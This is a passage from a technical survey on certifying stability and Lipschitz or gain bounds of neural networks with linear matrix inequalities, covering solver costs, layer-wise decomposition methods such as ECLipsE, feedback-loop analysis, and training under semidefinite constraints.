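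Gramlich and colleagues also review two older ways to avoid a large search over P. Cutting-plane methods optimise P in an inner loop and the multipliers in an outer one, which works well if there are very few multipliers. The other method replaces the LMI with a condition that must hold at every frequency, but tests only a sample of frequencies. This gives only a lower bound on the optimum, so a gain computed this way may be too small and is not a certified bound.

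The easiest way to reduce the computation is to use a simpler P, such as a diagonal one, which has only n unknowns. At 1,000 neurons, this shrinks H from 2 TB to 8 MB. A diagonal P can miss certificates that a full P would find, but it misses none for the discrete-time networks whose LMI reduces to the diagonal test W'ΛW < Λ.

### First-order methods, GPUs and learned solvers

First-order methods never form H. The widely used first-order solvers COSMO and SCS alternate between two operations. One solves a sparse linear system, which needs only matrix-vector products. The other computes the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix and sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the nearest positive semidefinite matrix. For a Lyapunov LMI with 40 states, the constraint data have 64,040 non-zero entries, about n³, compared with 672,400 entries in H. However, a first-order method may take hundreds or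 thousands of iterations, and its progress slows as the required accuracy increases.

In *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers*, Oshin, Ghosh and Theodorou (2026) trained a small neural network to adjust COSMO's internal parameters at every iteration. They trained it separately for each type of problem, on 100 examples, and ran it on a graphics processor (GPU). One type was finding a Lyapunov matrix with 820 unknowns for a linear model with 40 states. The learned version needed a median of 235 iterations, compared with 590 for the best fixed parameters.

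On this problem, however, the learned solver took a median of 1.09 seconds on the GPU, while the standard version of COSMO took 0.46 seconds on an ordinary processor and Clarabel, an interior-point solver, took 0.59. The learned solver was the fastest on larger problems, such as an SDP from graph theory with 5,050 unknowns, where it took 0.36 seconds and Clarabel took 4.27. The GPU helped most when solving many problems at once. The learned solver took 5 seconds for a batch of 64 of these graph problems, compared with 72 for COSMO and 276 for Clarabel, which solved them one after another.

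All these times are for a tolerance of 10⁻³, and Oshin and colleagues do not claim an advantage over interior-point solvers at tighter tolerances. Their method also does not speed up the eigenvalue computation, whose operation count grows with the cube of the number of rows. It therefore helps with many unknowns or many separate constraints, but much less with a single large LMI, the kind a neural model produces.

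Qian and Morris (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs to Solve Linear SDPs*, predict the solution itself with a graph neural network. Their largest problems were relaxations of max-cut, a graph-partitioning problem, with matrices of 500 rows. On the slowest of these, SCS took 328 seconds and the prediction took 0.15 seconds. Starting SCS from the prediction cut its time to 77 seconds, and the largest reduction on any instance was 80.7 percent.

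These savings probably overstate what a user would see on a new problem. Qian and Morris had only 13 such instances and measured the savings on the same ones they used to train the network, because they wanted to test whether it could fit them at all. On randomly generated max-cut problems with 150 rows, the warm start saved 38 percent. In the max-cut tests, the predictions violated the constraints by about 0.003 on average, so they are good starting points that a solver still has to refine.

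### Checking a certificate

Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one. Given P and Λ, the check is to substitute them into the LMI and test whether one matrix is positive definite. The standard test is a Cholesky factorisation, which writes the matrix as R'R with R upper triangular and fails if the matrix is not positive definite. For a matrix with r rows, this takes r³/3 operations and the memory to store one matrix of that size.

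For a linear model with 4,096 states, checking a given P by forming P − A'PA and factorising it takes about 3 seconds on the processor assumed above. Each matrix occupies 134 MB. A single Newton step in the search for P would take 62 years, because it has to account for how every pair of unknowns interacts.

(For a linear model nobody needs the slow search, since Lyapunov's linear equation also gives P in about n³ operations. The SDP becomes necessary when multipliers are unknown as well.)

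Since the check doesn't depend on where P and Λ came from, a fast and unreliable method can propose them. A bad proposal costs time but cannot lead to a false certificate. The proposal can even come from a formula. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive several formulas that always satisfy the LipSDP inequality. For one hidden layer, the simplest is

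Λ = (c g²/|W₀|²) I, with 0 < c < 2,

where |W₀| is the largest singular value of W₀. The smallest valid g then follows from an eigenvalue calculation. For deeper networks, similar formulas run from one layer to the next, and the number of such calculations grows only in proportion to the depth.

For the earlier network with two ReLU neurons and three outputs, the SDP with diagonal multipliers gives 1.5. Multiplying the largest singular values of the two weight matrices gives 2.45. The formula gives 1.73 with c = 1, the choice in an earlier method called ECLipsE-Fast, and 1.5 with c = 4/3, so in this case a good c matches the SDP without a solver. Syed and Hu argue that c = 1 is unnecessarily conservative in general, but the best choice for each layer depends on the others.

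### Tolerances and rounding

A solver stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, so the P it returns may violate the LMI slightly. For example, the model x(t+1) = 1.01x(t) is unstable, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻³ could certify it as stable. With P = 0.01, P − A'PA is −0.0002, which violates the LMI by less than the tolerance.

Requiring P ≥ 1 exposes this error, because the violation is then at least 0.02. It does not help with a coefficient of 1.0004, for which P = 1 violates the inequality by only 0.0008. A better safeguard is to require P − A'PA ≥ I instead of > 0. This excludes no stable model, since a valid P can always be scaled up to satisfy it, and it leaves a margin much larger than the tolerance.

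Oshin and colleagues build in such a margin by requiring A'P + PA ≤ −I. If no entry of the 40-by-40 matrix A'P + PA is off by more than 10⁻³, its eigenvalues move by at most 0.04, so A'P + PA ≤ −0.96I still holds. So a rough solution is enough to prove stability if the LMI has a margin.

A gain bound has no such freedom, because the best bound lies on the boundary of what the LMI allows. In the earlier example x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), only P = 2 certifies g = 2, and even P = 2.000001 fails. At g = 2.01, any P between about 1.88 and 2.15 works. In practice, one therefore finds the smallest g, raises it by a fraction of a percent, and solves again for a P well inside the feasible set.

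The final check must use the LMI matrix recomputed from P and Λ. First-order solvers such as COSMO also keep a separate matrix that matches the LMI matrix only to within the tolerance. Testing that separate matrix would not show that the LMI holds, because it is positive semidefinite by construction.

Rounding also affects the check, but exact arithmetic is one way to make it rigorous. P, Λ and the stored weights are all fractions, so a computer can form the LMI matrix and factorise it without rounding. This is slow for large matrices because the fractions become very long.

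The second way uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and bounds the rounding error. In double precision, each operation has a relative error of at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. For a matrix with r rows, the total error of a Cholesky factorisation is at most about (r + 1) × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the trace. If the factorisation still succeeds after we subtract slightly more than this bound from every diagonal entry, the original matrix is positive definite. With 202 rows and a trace of 1,000, the amount to subtract is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. We also need a similar allowance for the errors made in forming the matrix.

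Even an exact check applies only to the model run in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the state at every step. Rounding does little harm to a contracting model. If it moves the state by at most δ per step, measured in the norm that P defines, and the contraction factor is α, the accumulated error never exceeds δ/(1 − α). For α = 0.9, this bound is 10δ.

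## Splitting one large inequality into small ones

Most entries of the matrix in a deep network's LMI are zero, but an interior-point solver gains little from this. Several methods use the zeros directly to replace the large LMI with a chain of small ones, each no bigger than the combined size of two or three neighbouring layers. The LMI is easy to split for a feedforward network, but a network in a feedback loop requires an extra step because the loop connects the last layer to the first.

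### Why only neighbouring layers interact

Take a feedforward network with L hidden layers:

z₀ = u, zₖ = σ(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, L, y = Cz_L.

The slope inequality for layer k is 2Δzₖ'Λₖ(WₖΔzₖ₋₁ − Δzₖ) ≥ 0. It contains the outputs of layers k − 1 and k and nothing else, so no term of the LMI multiplies signals from layers further apart. For two hidden layers, the LMI for a gain bound g is

[[I, −W₁'Λ₁, 0], [−Λ₁W₁, 2Λ₁, −W₂'Λ₂], [0, −Λ₂W₂, 2Λ₂ − C'C/g²]] ≥ 0.

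This is the earlier form divided by g², with the factor absorbed into the multipliers. Each further layer adds one block to the diagonal and one on either side of it, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal. With 60 layers of 50 neurons, about 95 percent of the blocks are zero.

A network with scalar weights is small enough to follow every method by hand. Let

y = 3σ(2σ(u)),

with ReLU as σ. For positive u the output is 6u, so the true Lipschitz constant is 6. The LMI reads

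[[1, −λ₁, 0], [−λ₁, 2λ₁, −2λ₂], [0, −2λ₂, 2λ₂ − 9/g²]] ≥ 0.

### Chordal decomposition

The first and last rows of this matrix have nothing in common except the middle entry, 2λ₁. We can divide that entry into two parts, s and 2λ₁ − s, and ask for two smaller inequalities:

[[1, −λ₁], [−λ₁, s]] ≥ 0 and [[2λ₁ − s, −2λ₂], [−2λ₂, 2λ₂ − 9/g²]] ≥ 0.

The large inequality is the sum of the two small ones, so it holds if they both do. At g = 6, both hold with no slack when λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1/4 and s = 1.

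Conversely, whenever the large inequality holds, some s makes both small ones hold, so the split excludes no certificate. This follows from a theorem about sparse matrices. The graph of a sparse matrix has one vertex per row and an edge wherever the matrix may have a non-zero entry. It is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. If the graph is chordal, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each with non-zero entries only in the rows and columns of one maximal clique (a group of mutually connected vertices that cannot be enlarged). In a layered network, the maximal cliques are the pairs of adjacent layers.

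*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* applies the theorem to LipSDP. For its largest test network, with 50 layers of up to 50 neurons, it replaces a 2,452-row matrix with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows each, without changing the optimal bound. The solver must also determine how to divide the block of each shared layer, which adds 48 symmetric 50 × 50 matrices, or 61,200 unknowns, to about 2,450 multipliers.

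On random networks, the decomposed version was much faster than the original beyond about 20 layers. Below 10 layers it may not be faster, because there are too few small matrices for the time saved to outweigh the time added by the extra unknowns. The decomposed version also used more memory and processor capacity than the original.

### Eliminating one layer at a time

The solver does not have to search for s. In the scalar example, the first small inequality needs s ≥ λ₁², and the second is easiest to satisfy when s is as small as possible. So take s = λ₁², which leaves M₁ = 2λ₁ − λ₁² for the second inequality. Eliminating the middle row in the same way leaves

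M₂ = 2λ₂ − 4λ₂²/M₁,

and the bound g is valid if M₂ ≥ 9/g². With λ₁ = 1 we get M₁ = 1, and then λ₂ = 1/4 gives M₂ = 1/4 and g = 6. A poorer first choice, λ₁ = 0.5, leaves M₁ = 0.75. Even the best λ₂, which is 3/16, then gives only g = 6.93.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, use this elimination for layers of any width. It is a block version of the Cholesky factorisation. Start from M₀ = I and compute

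Mₖ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ'Λₖ

for each layer in turn. The strict LMI holds if and only if every Mₖ is positive definite and M_L > C'C/g². For given multipliers this is an exact test, and it never handles a matrix larger than one layer. The smallest g² it allows is the largest eigenvalue of CM_L⁻¹C'.

The approximation enters with the choice of multipliers. The full SDP chooses all of them together, while ECLipsE goes through the network once and fixes each Λₖ before it looks beyond the next layer. At layer k it solves a small SDP for the largest number c with

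Mₖ ≥ cWₖ₊₁'Wₖ₊₁,

which keeps Mₖ large in the directions that the next layer amplifies. For scalar weights this greedy choice is optimal, because a larger M₁ can only help later on.

With more than one neuron per layer, it can go wrong. Consider two separate channels,

y₁ = σ(2σ(u₁)) and y₂ = 2σ(σ(u₂)).

Each channel has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and so does the whole network. In the first step, the weight of 2 in the first channel limits c to 1/4. The second channel's multiplier can then take any value between 0.134 and 1.866 without affecting c. A value of 1 gives the correct bound of 2, but a value at either end of the range gives a bound of 4, because the second channel's large weight is in the next layer, which the first step does not include.

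The loss was tiny on random networks. Xu and Sivaranjani rescaled each layer's weight matrix to a norm drawn between 0.4 and 1.8, so that the Lipschitz constants would be neither huge nor negligible, and ran all the experiments on a laptop. The table gives results for 100 neurons per layer.

| Method | 20 layers: bound | Time | 100 layers: bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.346 | – | 95.3 | – |
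| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.310 | 0.07 s | 74.6 | 0.19 s |
| ECLipsE | 0.276 | 36 s | 57.7 | 189 s |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 0.276 | 789 s | no result in 15 minutes | – |

In the tests where LipSDP finished and the bound was not close to zero, ECLipsE and LipSDP differed by at most about 1 percent. The largest gap occurred at 75 layers of 20 neurons.

### Multipliers from a formula

ECLipsE-Fast, the second method of Xu and Sivaranjani, needs no solver. It gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier, the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of

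Γₖ = WₖMₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ'.

This makes the smallest eigenvalue of Mₖ as large as a single multiplier can, but it does not use the weights of the next layer. For the two channels above, it gives 3.02, between the true value of 2 and the product of the layer norms, which is 4.

Many such formulas are possible, because Mₖ is positive definite exactly when Λₖ⁻¹ > Γₖ/2, so any diagonal Λₖ⁻¹ that exceeds Γₖ/2 gives a valid bound. Syed and Hu derive several formulas from this condition, including the one with the factor c described earlier. Another uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This formula needs only the row sums of |Γₖ|, which take less time to compute than an eigenvalue, and it gives every neuron its own multiplier. For the two channels it gives the exact value,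 2, because the channels do not interact. A third formula handles the diagonal of Γₖ separately and applies the eigenvalue bound only to the rest.

None of the formulas is always best. On random networks with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the row sums lowered ECLipsE-Fast's bound from 74.6 to 67.6, but they made it worse on three of four small digit classifiers. On the classifier with 400 neurons per layer, for example, they gave 21.4 instead of 19.9, and the third formula did best, with 18.9. Since each formula takes a fraction of a second to a few seconds, Syed and Hu suggest computing all of them and keeping the lowest result, which is valid because every formula gives an upper bound.

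### Depth and width

For L layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give operation counts that grow as L⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, Lm⁴ for ECLipsE and Lm³ for ECLipsE-Fast, the closed-form version. Splitting the inequality therefore helps mainly with depth, although LipSDP's measured times grow more slowly than its operation count. With 80 neurons per layer, going from 20 to 100 layers multiplied ECLipsE's time by 5.5, almost in proportion to the depth. Widening a 50-layer network from 150 to 200 neurons per layer multiplied it by 3.6, and at 300 neurons ECLipsE did not finish within half an hour. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

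Chordal decomposition has the same limitation, since its small matrices are as wide as two layers. For very wide layers, the options are the closed-form bounds and methods that exploit structure within each layer.

Convolutional layers have such structure, because they apply the same small filter at every position of an image. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* treats the layers of a network as the time steps of a dynamical system and looks for a function Δzₖ'XₖΔzₖ that does not increase from one layer to the next. In the scalar example, working backwards from the output gives |Δy|² = 9|Δz₂|² ≤ 36|Δz₁|² ≤ 36|Δu|². Each type of layer has its own small LMI that links the matrix before it to the matrix after it.

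For a convolution, the method uses the same matrix at every pixel and describes the filter by a two-dimensional state-space model. The size of the LMI then depends on the filter and the number of channels, but not on the image size. With a 3-by-3 filter and 16 channels in and out, the LMI has 80 rows. Written as an ordinary layer, the same convolution on a 28-by-28 image would have 12,544 neurons. Using one matrix for all pixels may make the bound looser. Max-pooling layers also require a diagonal matrix.

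EP-LipSDP keeps the full LipSDP problem but saves memory by solving it with a first-order method. It replaces the LMI with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of its matrix, and its exact optimum equals that of LipSDP. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran the algorithm on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, the result was 1.7 times the product of the layer norms at 20 layers and 156 times at 30, which makes it useless as a bound. But Wang and colleagues, discussed below, obtained their best results with the same algorithm on networks of up to 100 layers. The difference probably comes from the scaling of the weights or from how far the iterations had converged.

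### A network inside a loop

A feedback loop turns the chain of layers into a ring. Suppose a linear system with state x feeds the network and receives the output w of its last layer. The loop also contains a disturbance d, an output of interest e and an uncertain component, such as an actuator whose strength may vary by a few percent. In the full-order LMI, which describes every neuron, the terms with P connect the first block of the matrix to the last, so two opposite corners are no longer zero. The ring has no links between non-neighboring layers, so it is not chordal if it has four or more layers. Adding the loop's own signals to every small matrix restores the chordal pattern, but the small matrices must still be solved together, and their number grows with depth.

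Wang and colleagues cut the ring where the network meets the rest of the loop. Let ξ collect everything the first layer may depend on, namely the state, the output of the uncertain component and the disturbance. They look for a quadratic supply rate that the network respects. In the notation used here (theirs has other letters and opposite signs), the condition is

s(Δξ, Δw) = Δw'QΔw + 2Δw'SΔξ + Δξ'RΔξ ≥ 0

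for every pair of network inputs. The rest of the loop then has to satisfy

V(t+1) − V(t) + s(Δξ, Δw) ≤ g²|Δd|² − |Δe|²,

with a further multiplier term for the uncertain component. Since s is never negative, dropping it leaves the dissipation inequality for the gain bound g.

The first condition gives an LMI for the network alone. The second gives an LMI for everything else, and the last layer is the only part of the network that appears in it. The two LMIs are coupled only through the matrices Q, S and R. If all three are unknowns, the two LMIs together are equivalent to the full-order LMI, because any full-order certificate supplies suitable values for them.

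### The small-gain test

The oldest way to choose Q, S and R uses only the network's Lipschitz bound ℓ. Then Q = −I, S = 0 and R = ℓ²I, up to a common factor, and s ≥ 0 means |Δw| ≤ ℓ|Δξ|. This gives the small-gain test, which in its simplest form requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than 1, so that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round. Any of the estimators above can supply ℓ, so the test works for networks of almost any depth.

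The test discards the direction in which the network pushes. Take

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), w = −kσ(x), k > 0.

The chords of the combined map have slopes between 0.5 − k and 0.5, so the loop contracts for every k below 1.5. The small-gain test allows for any w with |Δw| ≤ k|Δx|, including w = +kx, which would give a slope of 0.5 + k. It therefore proves contraction only for k < 0.5.

Setting S to a non-zero value recovers the missing range. The network satisfies −Δw(Δw + kΔx) ≥ 0, which corresponds to Q = −1, S = −k/2 and R = 0. For k = 1, take P = 1 and subtract twice this expression from the drop in V. The remainder is

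0.75Δx² + ΔxΔw + Δw²,

which is positive unless both differences are zero. The same argument with other weights works up to k = 1.5.

### Alternating between the network and the loop

When the matrices Q, S and R are free, the network's LMI still grows with depth. To reduce it, Wang and colleagues first fix R and let a Lipschitz estimator choose the multipliers of every layer except the last. (Most estimators assume R = I. Factoring R as K'K and replacing W₁ with W₁K⁻¹ extends them to other R.) The layer-by-layer elimination then removes the earlier layers and leaves one LMI, with Q, S and the last layer's multipliers as unknowns. Its size depends on the number of entries in ξ and the widths of the last two layers. For 5,000 layers of 50 neurons and a loop with four entries in ξ, it has 104 rows, compared with 250,004 for the full-order LMI.

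Fixing R and most of the multipliers in advance could lose much of the benefit of the split, so for a trial value of g, the method alternates between the following steps.

1. An estimator computes the multipliers of all layers but the last, given the current R.
2. An SDP chooses P, Q, S, the last layer's multipliers and those of the uncertain component. It minimises a slack ν, the amount by which the loop's LMI falls short of holding. If ν is negative, the bound g is proved.
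3. Otherwise the method keeps Q, S and all the network's multipliers and chooses P, R and the multipliers of the uncertain component anew. A second elimination, which runs from the last layer back to the first, reduces the network's LMI to a single bound on R.
4. If ν is still not negative, the next round starts with the new R.

The first two steps can increase ν because the estimator is designed to produce a small Lipschitz bound, not a small ν, but the third step cannot. After ten rounds without success, the method returns "unknown", though a certificate may still exist.

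The full search is convex because the weights are fixed, so the only reason to alternate is to save memory. Alternating may stop before it reaches the best bound.

### Measured gain bounds

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic loops, one with a single state and one with five, each with an uncertain component. The networks had 50 neurons per layer and between 20 and 5,000 layers. All computations ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. For every method, they lowered g in steps of 0.01 until the method could no longer find a certificate. The table gives the lowest bound that each approach reached with any estimator.

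| Layers | One state: full LMI | Alternating | Small gain | Five states: full LMI | Alternating | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| 60 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 80 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.28 | out of memory | 7.73 | 9.35 |
| 100 | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 | out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| 5,000 | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |

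The full LMI could be solved for up to 60 layers. At those depths, the alternating method's bounds were within 3 percent of the full LMI's, while the small-gain bounds were 11 to 32 percent higher than the full LMI's. Both gaps were largest with five states and 40 layers, a depth the table omits. Chordal decomposition gave the same bounds as the full LMI, and both ran out of memory at 80 layers. In a separate timing test with 20 neurons per layer, the alternating method took about as long as the small-gain test. The times are for one run at the final value of g and exclude the search for it.

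The choice of estimator matters as much as the choice between the two approaches. With 100 layers and one state, the alternating method gave 6.49 with the best estimator and 10.32 with the worst, while the small-gain test gave 7.35 with a good estimator. EP-LipSDP gave the best results up to 100 layers. At 5,000 layers, EP-LipSDP ran out of memory and ECLipsE needed more than an hour, so both entries in the last row use closed-form multipliers.

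The third test used a trained network and a physical model of a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another in orbit, with relative position and velocity as its four states. A standard linear controller sets the thrust, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The strength of each of the two thrusters may be off by 5 percent. For the gain from a thrust disturbance to the state, the full LMI proved an upper bound of 1.15, the alternating method 1.23 (1.48 with its worst estimator), and the small-gain test 1.79. The network has only 514 neurons, so the full LMI was easy to solve and the decomposition was unnecessary, but the test is still a useful check on accuracy. The small-gain test did worse here than on the synthetic loops, with a bound 56 percent above that of the full LMI.

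### From synthetic networks to large trained models

The synthetic tests give good evidence about memory use, because the size of the matrices depends on the network's layer widths and depth, not on the values of its weights. A trained network of the same shape would therefore fit on the same laptop. The tests also compare the methods fairly, since all of them were run on the same networks.

They are much weaker evidence about whether a certificate would exist for a trained network, because the networks tested respond so little to their inputs that they are easy to certify. In the one-state loop, the state enters its own update with a factor of −0.5, and the network's 50 outputs are added together. A network with Lipschitz bound ℓ could therefore change the next state by up to √50 ℓ times the change in the present one. The small-gain test can succeed only if 0.5 + √50 ℓ < 1, or ℓ < 0.071.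 It succeeded at every depth, so each of these networks shrinks a change in its input at least fourteenfold. Wang and colleagues do not report how they drew the weights.

Ordinary training does not produce such small bounds. For the digit classifiers that Syed and Hu examined, with only three layers, the best closed-form bounds lie between 17 and 20, more than 200 times the limit for the one-state loop. These networks are classifiers, not controllers, and their true Lipschitz constants may be lower than the bounds. Still, a network with such a bound would fail the small-gain test in this loop at any depth, and the alternating method would have to make up the whole difference through S.

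The other gap is width. The 5,000-layer network has 12.5 million weights, but its layers are narrow, while large trained models have layers with thousands of neurons. The reduced LMI contains the matrix Q, which has a row for every neuron in the last nonlinear layer. Q has 1,275 free entries for 50 neurons, but would have 8.4 million for 4,096. That is as many as the matrix P of a model with 4,096 states, and a standard solver would again need about 560 TB of memory. The docking network avoids this problem because its last tanh layer has just two neurons. If a network instead ends in a linear layer, the method absorbs that layer into the surrounding system, so the width of the last hidden layer determines the size of Q. A diagonal Q would keep the problem small but loosen the bound.

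## Repairing or constraining a model with an explicit inequality

If a trained model doesn't satisfy its LMI, its designer can change the weights directly or retrain the model with the LMI as part of the training problem. Researchers have tried both, but only on small models. In the experiments below, the largest model trained with an LMI for stability has 30 states.

### Changing the weights after training

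Xu and Sivaranjani proposed a repair method in 2023 that works in three steps.

1. Train a neural differential equation without any constraint.
2. Find the smallest change to the weights, measured by the sum of squares, that makes the LMI hold.
3. Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, on fresh data.

The third step cannot undo the second, because the biases cancel in the difference between two trajectories. The second step is not convex, so they used a solver for nonlinear semidefinite problems.

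Their test system was a Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁ − x₁³ + u.

The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons and 128 weights, and it was trained on three simulated trajectories with added noise. The goal was a model that is passive with a margin, which means S = I/2, Q = −εI and R = −δI with ε and δ at least zero. The model trained without this constraint followed the true trajectories closely, but the search found no such values for it. The closest were ε = −0.0837 and δ = −0.1281.

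For the repaired model, the solver returned ε and δ of about 10⁻⁵. The weights changed by 1.44 in total, or roughly 0.13 each. After the biases were retrained, the plotted trajectories were again close to the true ones.

### Why the repair does not prove passivity

These numbers do not establish that the repaired model is passive, because the definition behind them is not the usual one. Standard dissipativity limits the growth of a storage function. Xu and Sivaranjani leave out the storage function and require

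s(Δu, Δy) ≥ 0

at every instant, for every pair of trajectories.

The standard and pointwise definitions give different results for the earlier passive model dx/dt = −x + u with y = x, whose storage is Δx²/2. Suppose that at some instant Δx = 1 and Δu = −1. The supply ΔyΔu is then −1, so the model is giving out energy. The standard definition allows this because the storage is falling at a rate of 2, faster than the model is giving out energy. The pointwise definition has no storage term, so the model fails it.

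No model of this kind can satisfy the pointwise inequality for passivity, because its output is the state, and the state and the input can take any values at any instant. Choosing Δu = −Δy makes the supply for passivity −|Δy|², whatever the weights are. With the values reported after the repair, it is about −1.00002|Δy|². The LMI that Xu and Sivaranjani print implies the pointwise inequality, so it has no solution for passivity, and the reported multipliers cannot satisfy it. The indices for the unrepaired model have the same problem, so they are not evidence that it lacked passivity either.

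Adding a storage function would correct the definition but would not by itself certify this network. The network computes the state's entire rate of change, and the LMI has to cover the case in which every neuron has slope 0. In that case, both trajectories have the same rate of change, the storage stays constant, and a negative supply again violates the inequality. One fix is to add linear terms outside the network, for example dx/dt = −x + u plus the network's output.

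The three-step scheme does not depend on the faulty definition and could be used with a correct LMI. Later work mostly builds the guarantee into training. For instance, *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* uses the standard definition and a storage function whose matrix P is learned along with the weights.

### Barriers during training

The log-determinant barrier that Revay and colleagues used for their 2020 recurrent networks keeps the LMI satisfied while the weights change. If F is the LMI matrix, training minimises

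loss − ρ log det F

for some small ρ > 0. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, developed this method for feedforward networks with a Lipschitz bound.

Take the one-state model x(t+1) = ax(t), and suppose that noisy data favour a = 1.01. With P = 1 the LMI is 1 − a² > 0, and training minimises

(a − 1.01)² − ρ log(1 − a²).

The minimum is at a = 0.982 for ρ = 0.001 and at a = 0.9995 for ρ = 10⁻⁵. The resulting model is stable for every positive ρ. But the barrier does not depend on the true coefficient, so the model moves towards the edge of the stable set as ρ shrinks.

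The guarantee holds only if training never leaves the feasible set. A gradient step has finite length, so it can jump across the barrier, and checking the sign of the determinant does not always catch this because a matrix with two negative eigenvalues can have a positive determinant. Pauli and colleagues therefore attempt a Cholesky factorisation of F after every update. This check adds no computation, because the gradient of log det F requires the same factorisation. To avoid failures, they use small steps and shrink them during training. They also need to start inside the feasible set, which is easy for a Lipschitz bound because any network with small enough weights satisfies it.

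Their earlier method alternated between ordinary training and a projection onto the LMI, which required solving SDPs during training. The barrier method requires no SDPs and also lets the weights and multipliers vary together, although the constraint is then no longer convex.

For a layered network, F is block-tridiagonal, which reduces the computation further. The inverse of F is a full matrix, but the gradient uses only its blocks on and next to the diagonal, which a recursion over the layers can compute. With L layers of equal width, the number of operations grows as L instead of L³. This made the method practical for the convolutional discriminators of Wasserstein generative adversarial networks, image generators whose training requires a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A recurrent model with a full P generally has no such pattern, but direct parameterisations have since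 made the barrier unnecessary for many of these models.

### Convex training with most weights fixed

Even with a convex set of models, the simulation error usually makes training non-convex. Ravasio, Sbardi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks*, avoid this by training only the output equation,

y = Cx + D₂₁w + D₂₂u.

Only C, D₂₁ and D₂₂ are fitted to data. All the other matrices are chosen beforehand, partly at random and partly by solving the contraction LMI. The state update also takes the output y as an input, and during training this is the recorded output rather than the model's own. A single simulation therefore gives the states and neuron outputs, and fitting the three remaining matrices is a least-squares problem. The simulation starts from an arbitrary state, but contraction ensures that the effect of this choice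 soon fades.

Once the model runs on its own output, the loop closes and the original contraction certificate no longer applies. If the output enters the state update through a fixed matrix K, the state matrix changes from A₀ to A = A₀ + KC. The stability LMI for the finished model contains the product PKC, with a known matrix between two unknowns. Multiplying the LMI on both sides by P⁻¹ turns this into

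AP⁻¹ = A₀P⁻¹ + K(CP⁻¹),

which is linear in the new unknowns P⁻¹ and CP⁻¹. The multipliers need the same treatment.

If the resulting LMI holds, the model has incremental input-to-state stability, which means that the distance between two trajectories is at most the sum of a term that depends on their initial distance and decays over time, and a term that depends on the largest difference between their inputs. This property is dissipativity for differences with the state as output, a negative definite Q, and S = 0.

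The least-squares error is no longer convex in the new unknowns. It would be convex if the matrix formed from P⁻¹ and its counterparts were proportional to a matrix computed from the recorded signals, but the stability LMI usually rules that out. Ravasio and colleagues therefore penalise the gap between the two matrices. The solver finds a global optimum of this modified problem, not of the original fit. The modification does not affect the stability guarantee.

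They tested the stability LMI on a simulated process that neutralises acidity, using 5,000 training samples. The model had 20 states and 14 neurons, and they trained only 35 of its weights. They compared it with a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, both trained with existing procedures for imposing the same kind of stability.

| Model | Fit on test data | Training time |
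|---|---|---|
| Convex training | 92.1% | 1.1 s |
| GRU | 93.5% | 50 min |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 75 min |

The speed-up of more than 2,000 times is worth losing less than two points of accuracy, at least on this single-input, single-output process.

Their larger models have a weaker guarantee. For their models of an irrigation network and a chemical plant, the only LMI imposed was the earlier uniqueness condition for the neuron equations, 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁'Λ > 0, which does not guarantee stability. The irrigation model covered 15 pools with 246 states and 89 neurons, and training took 0.43 seconds per pool because each pool's part of the model was fitted separately. The chemical plant model had 55 states and fitted better than a GRU model (84 percent against 75).

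Imposing stability on a whole network of submodels couples them in one LMI, and Ravasio and colleagues leave splitting that problem to future work. Without any special structure, the stability LMI for 246 states would have two symmetric 246 × 246 matrices among its unknowns, with more than 60,000 independent entries in total. An interior-point solver would need about 30 GB to store its Newton matrix.

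### A network that outputs certificates

*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) applies the constraint to a network's output instead of its weights. The network takes the matrices of a linear system and returns a certificate for it, so a user with many similar systems does not have to run a solver for each one.

In one of their tasks the system is dx/dt = Ax + Bd, with a disturbance of size |d| ≤ 1. The network has to find a P for which no trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid x'Px ≤ 1 can leave it. By the S-procedure, it is enough that

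[[A'P + PA + τP, PB], [B'P, −τI]] ≤ 0, with τ = 0.1.

(The paper prints −τP in the first block. With that sign the condition would accept the interval |x| ≤ 5.8 for dx/dt = −0.1x + d, although a constant disturbance of 1 drives x to 10. The correct sign gives |x| ≤ 10.)

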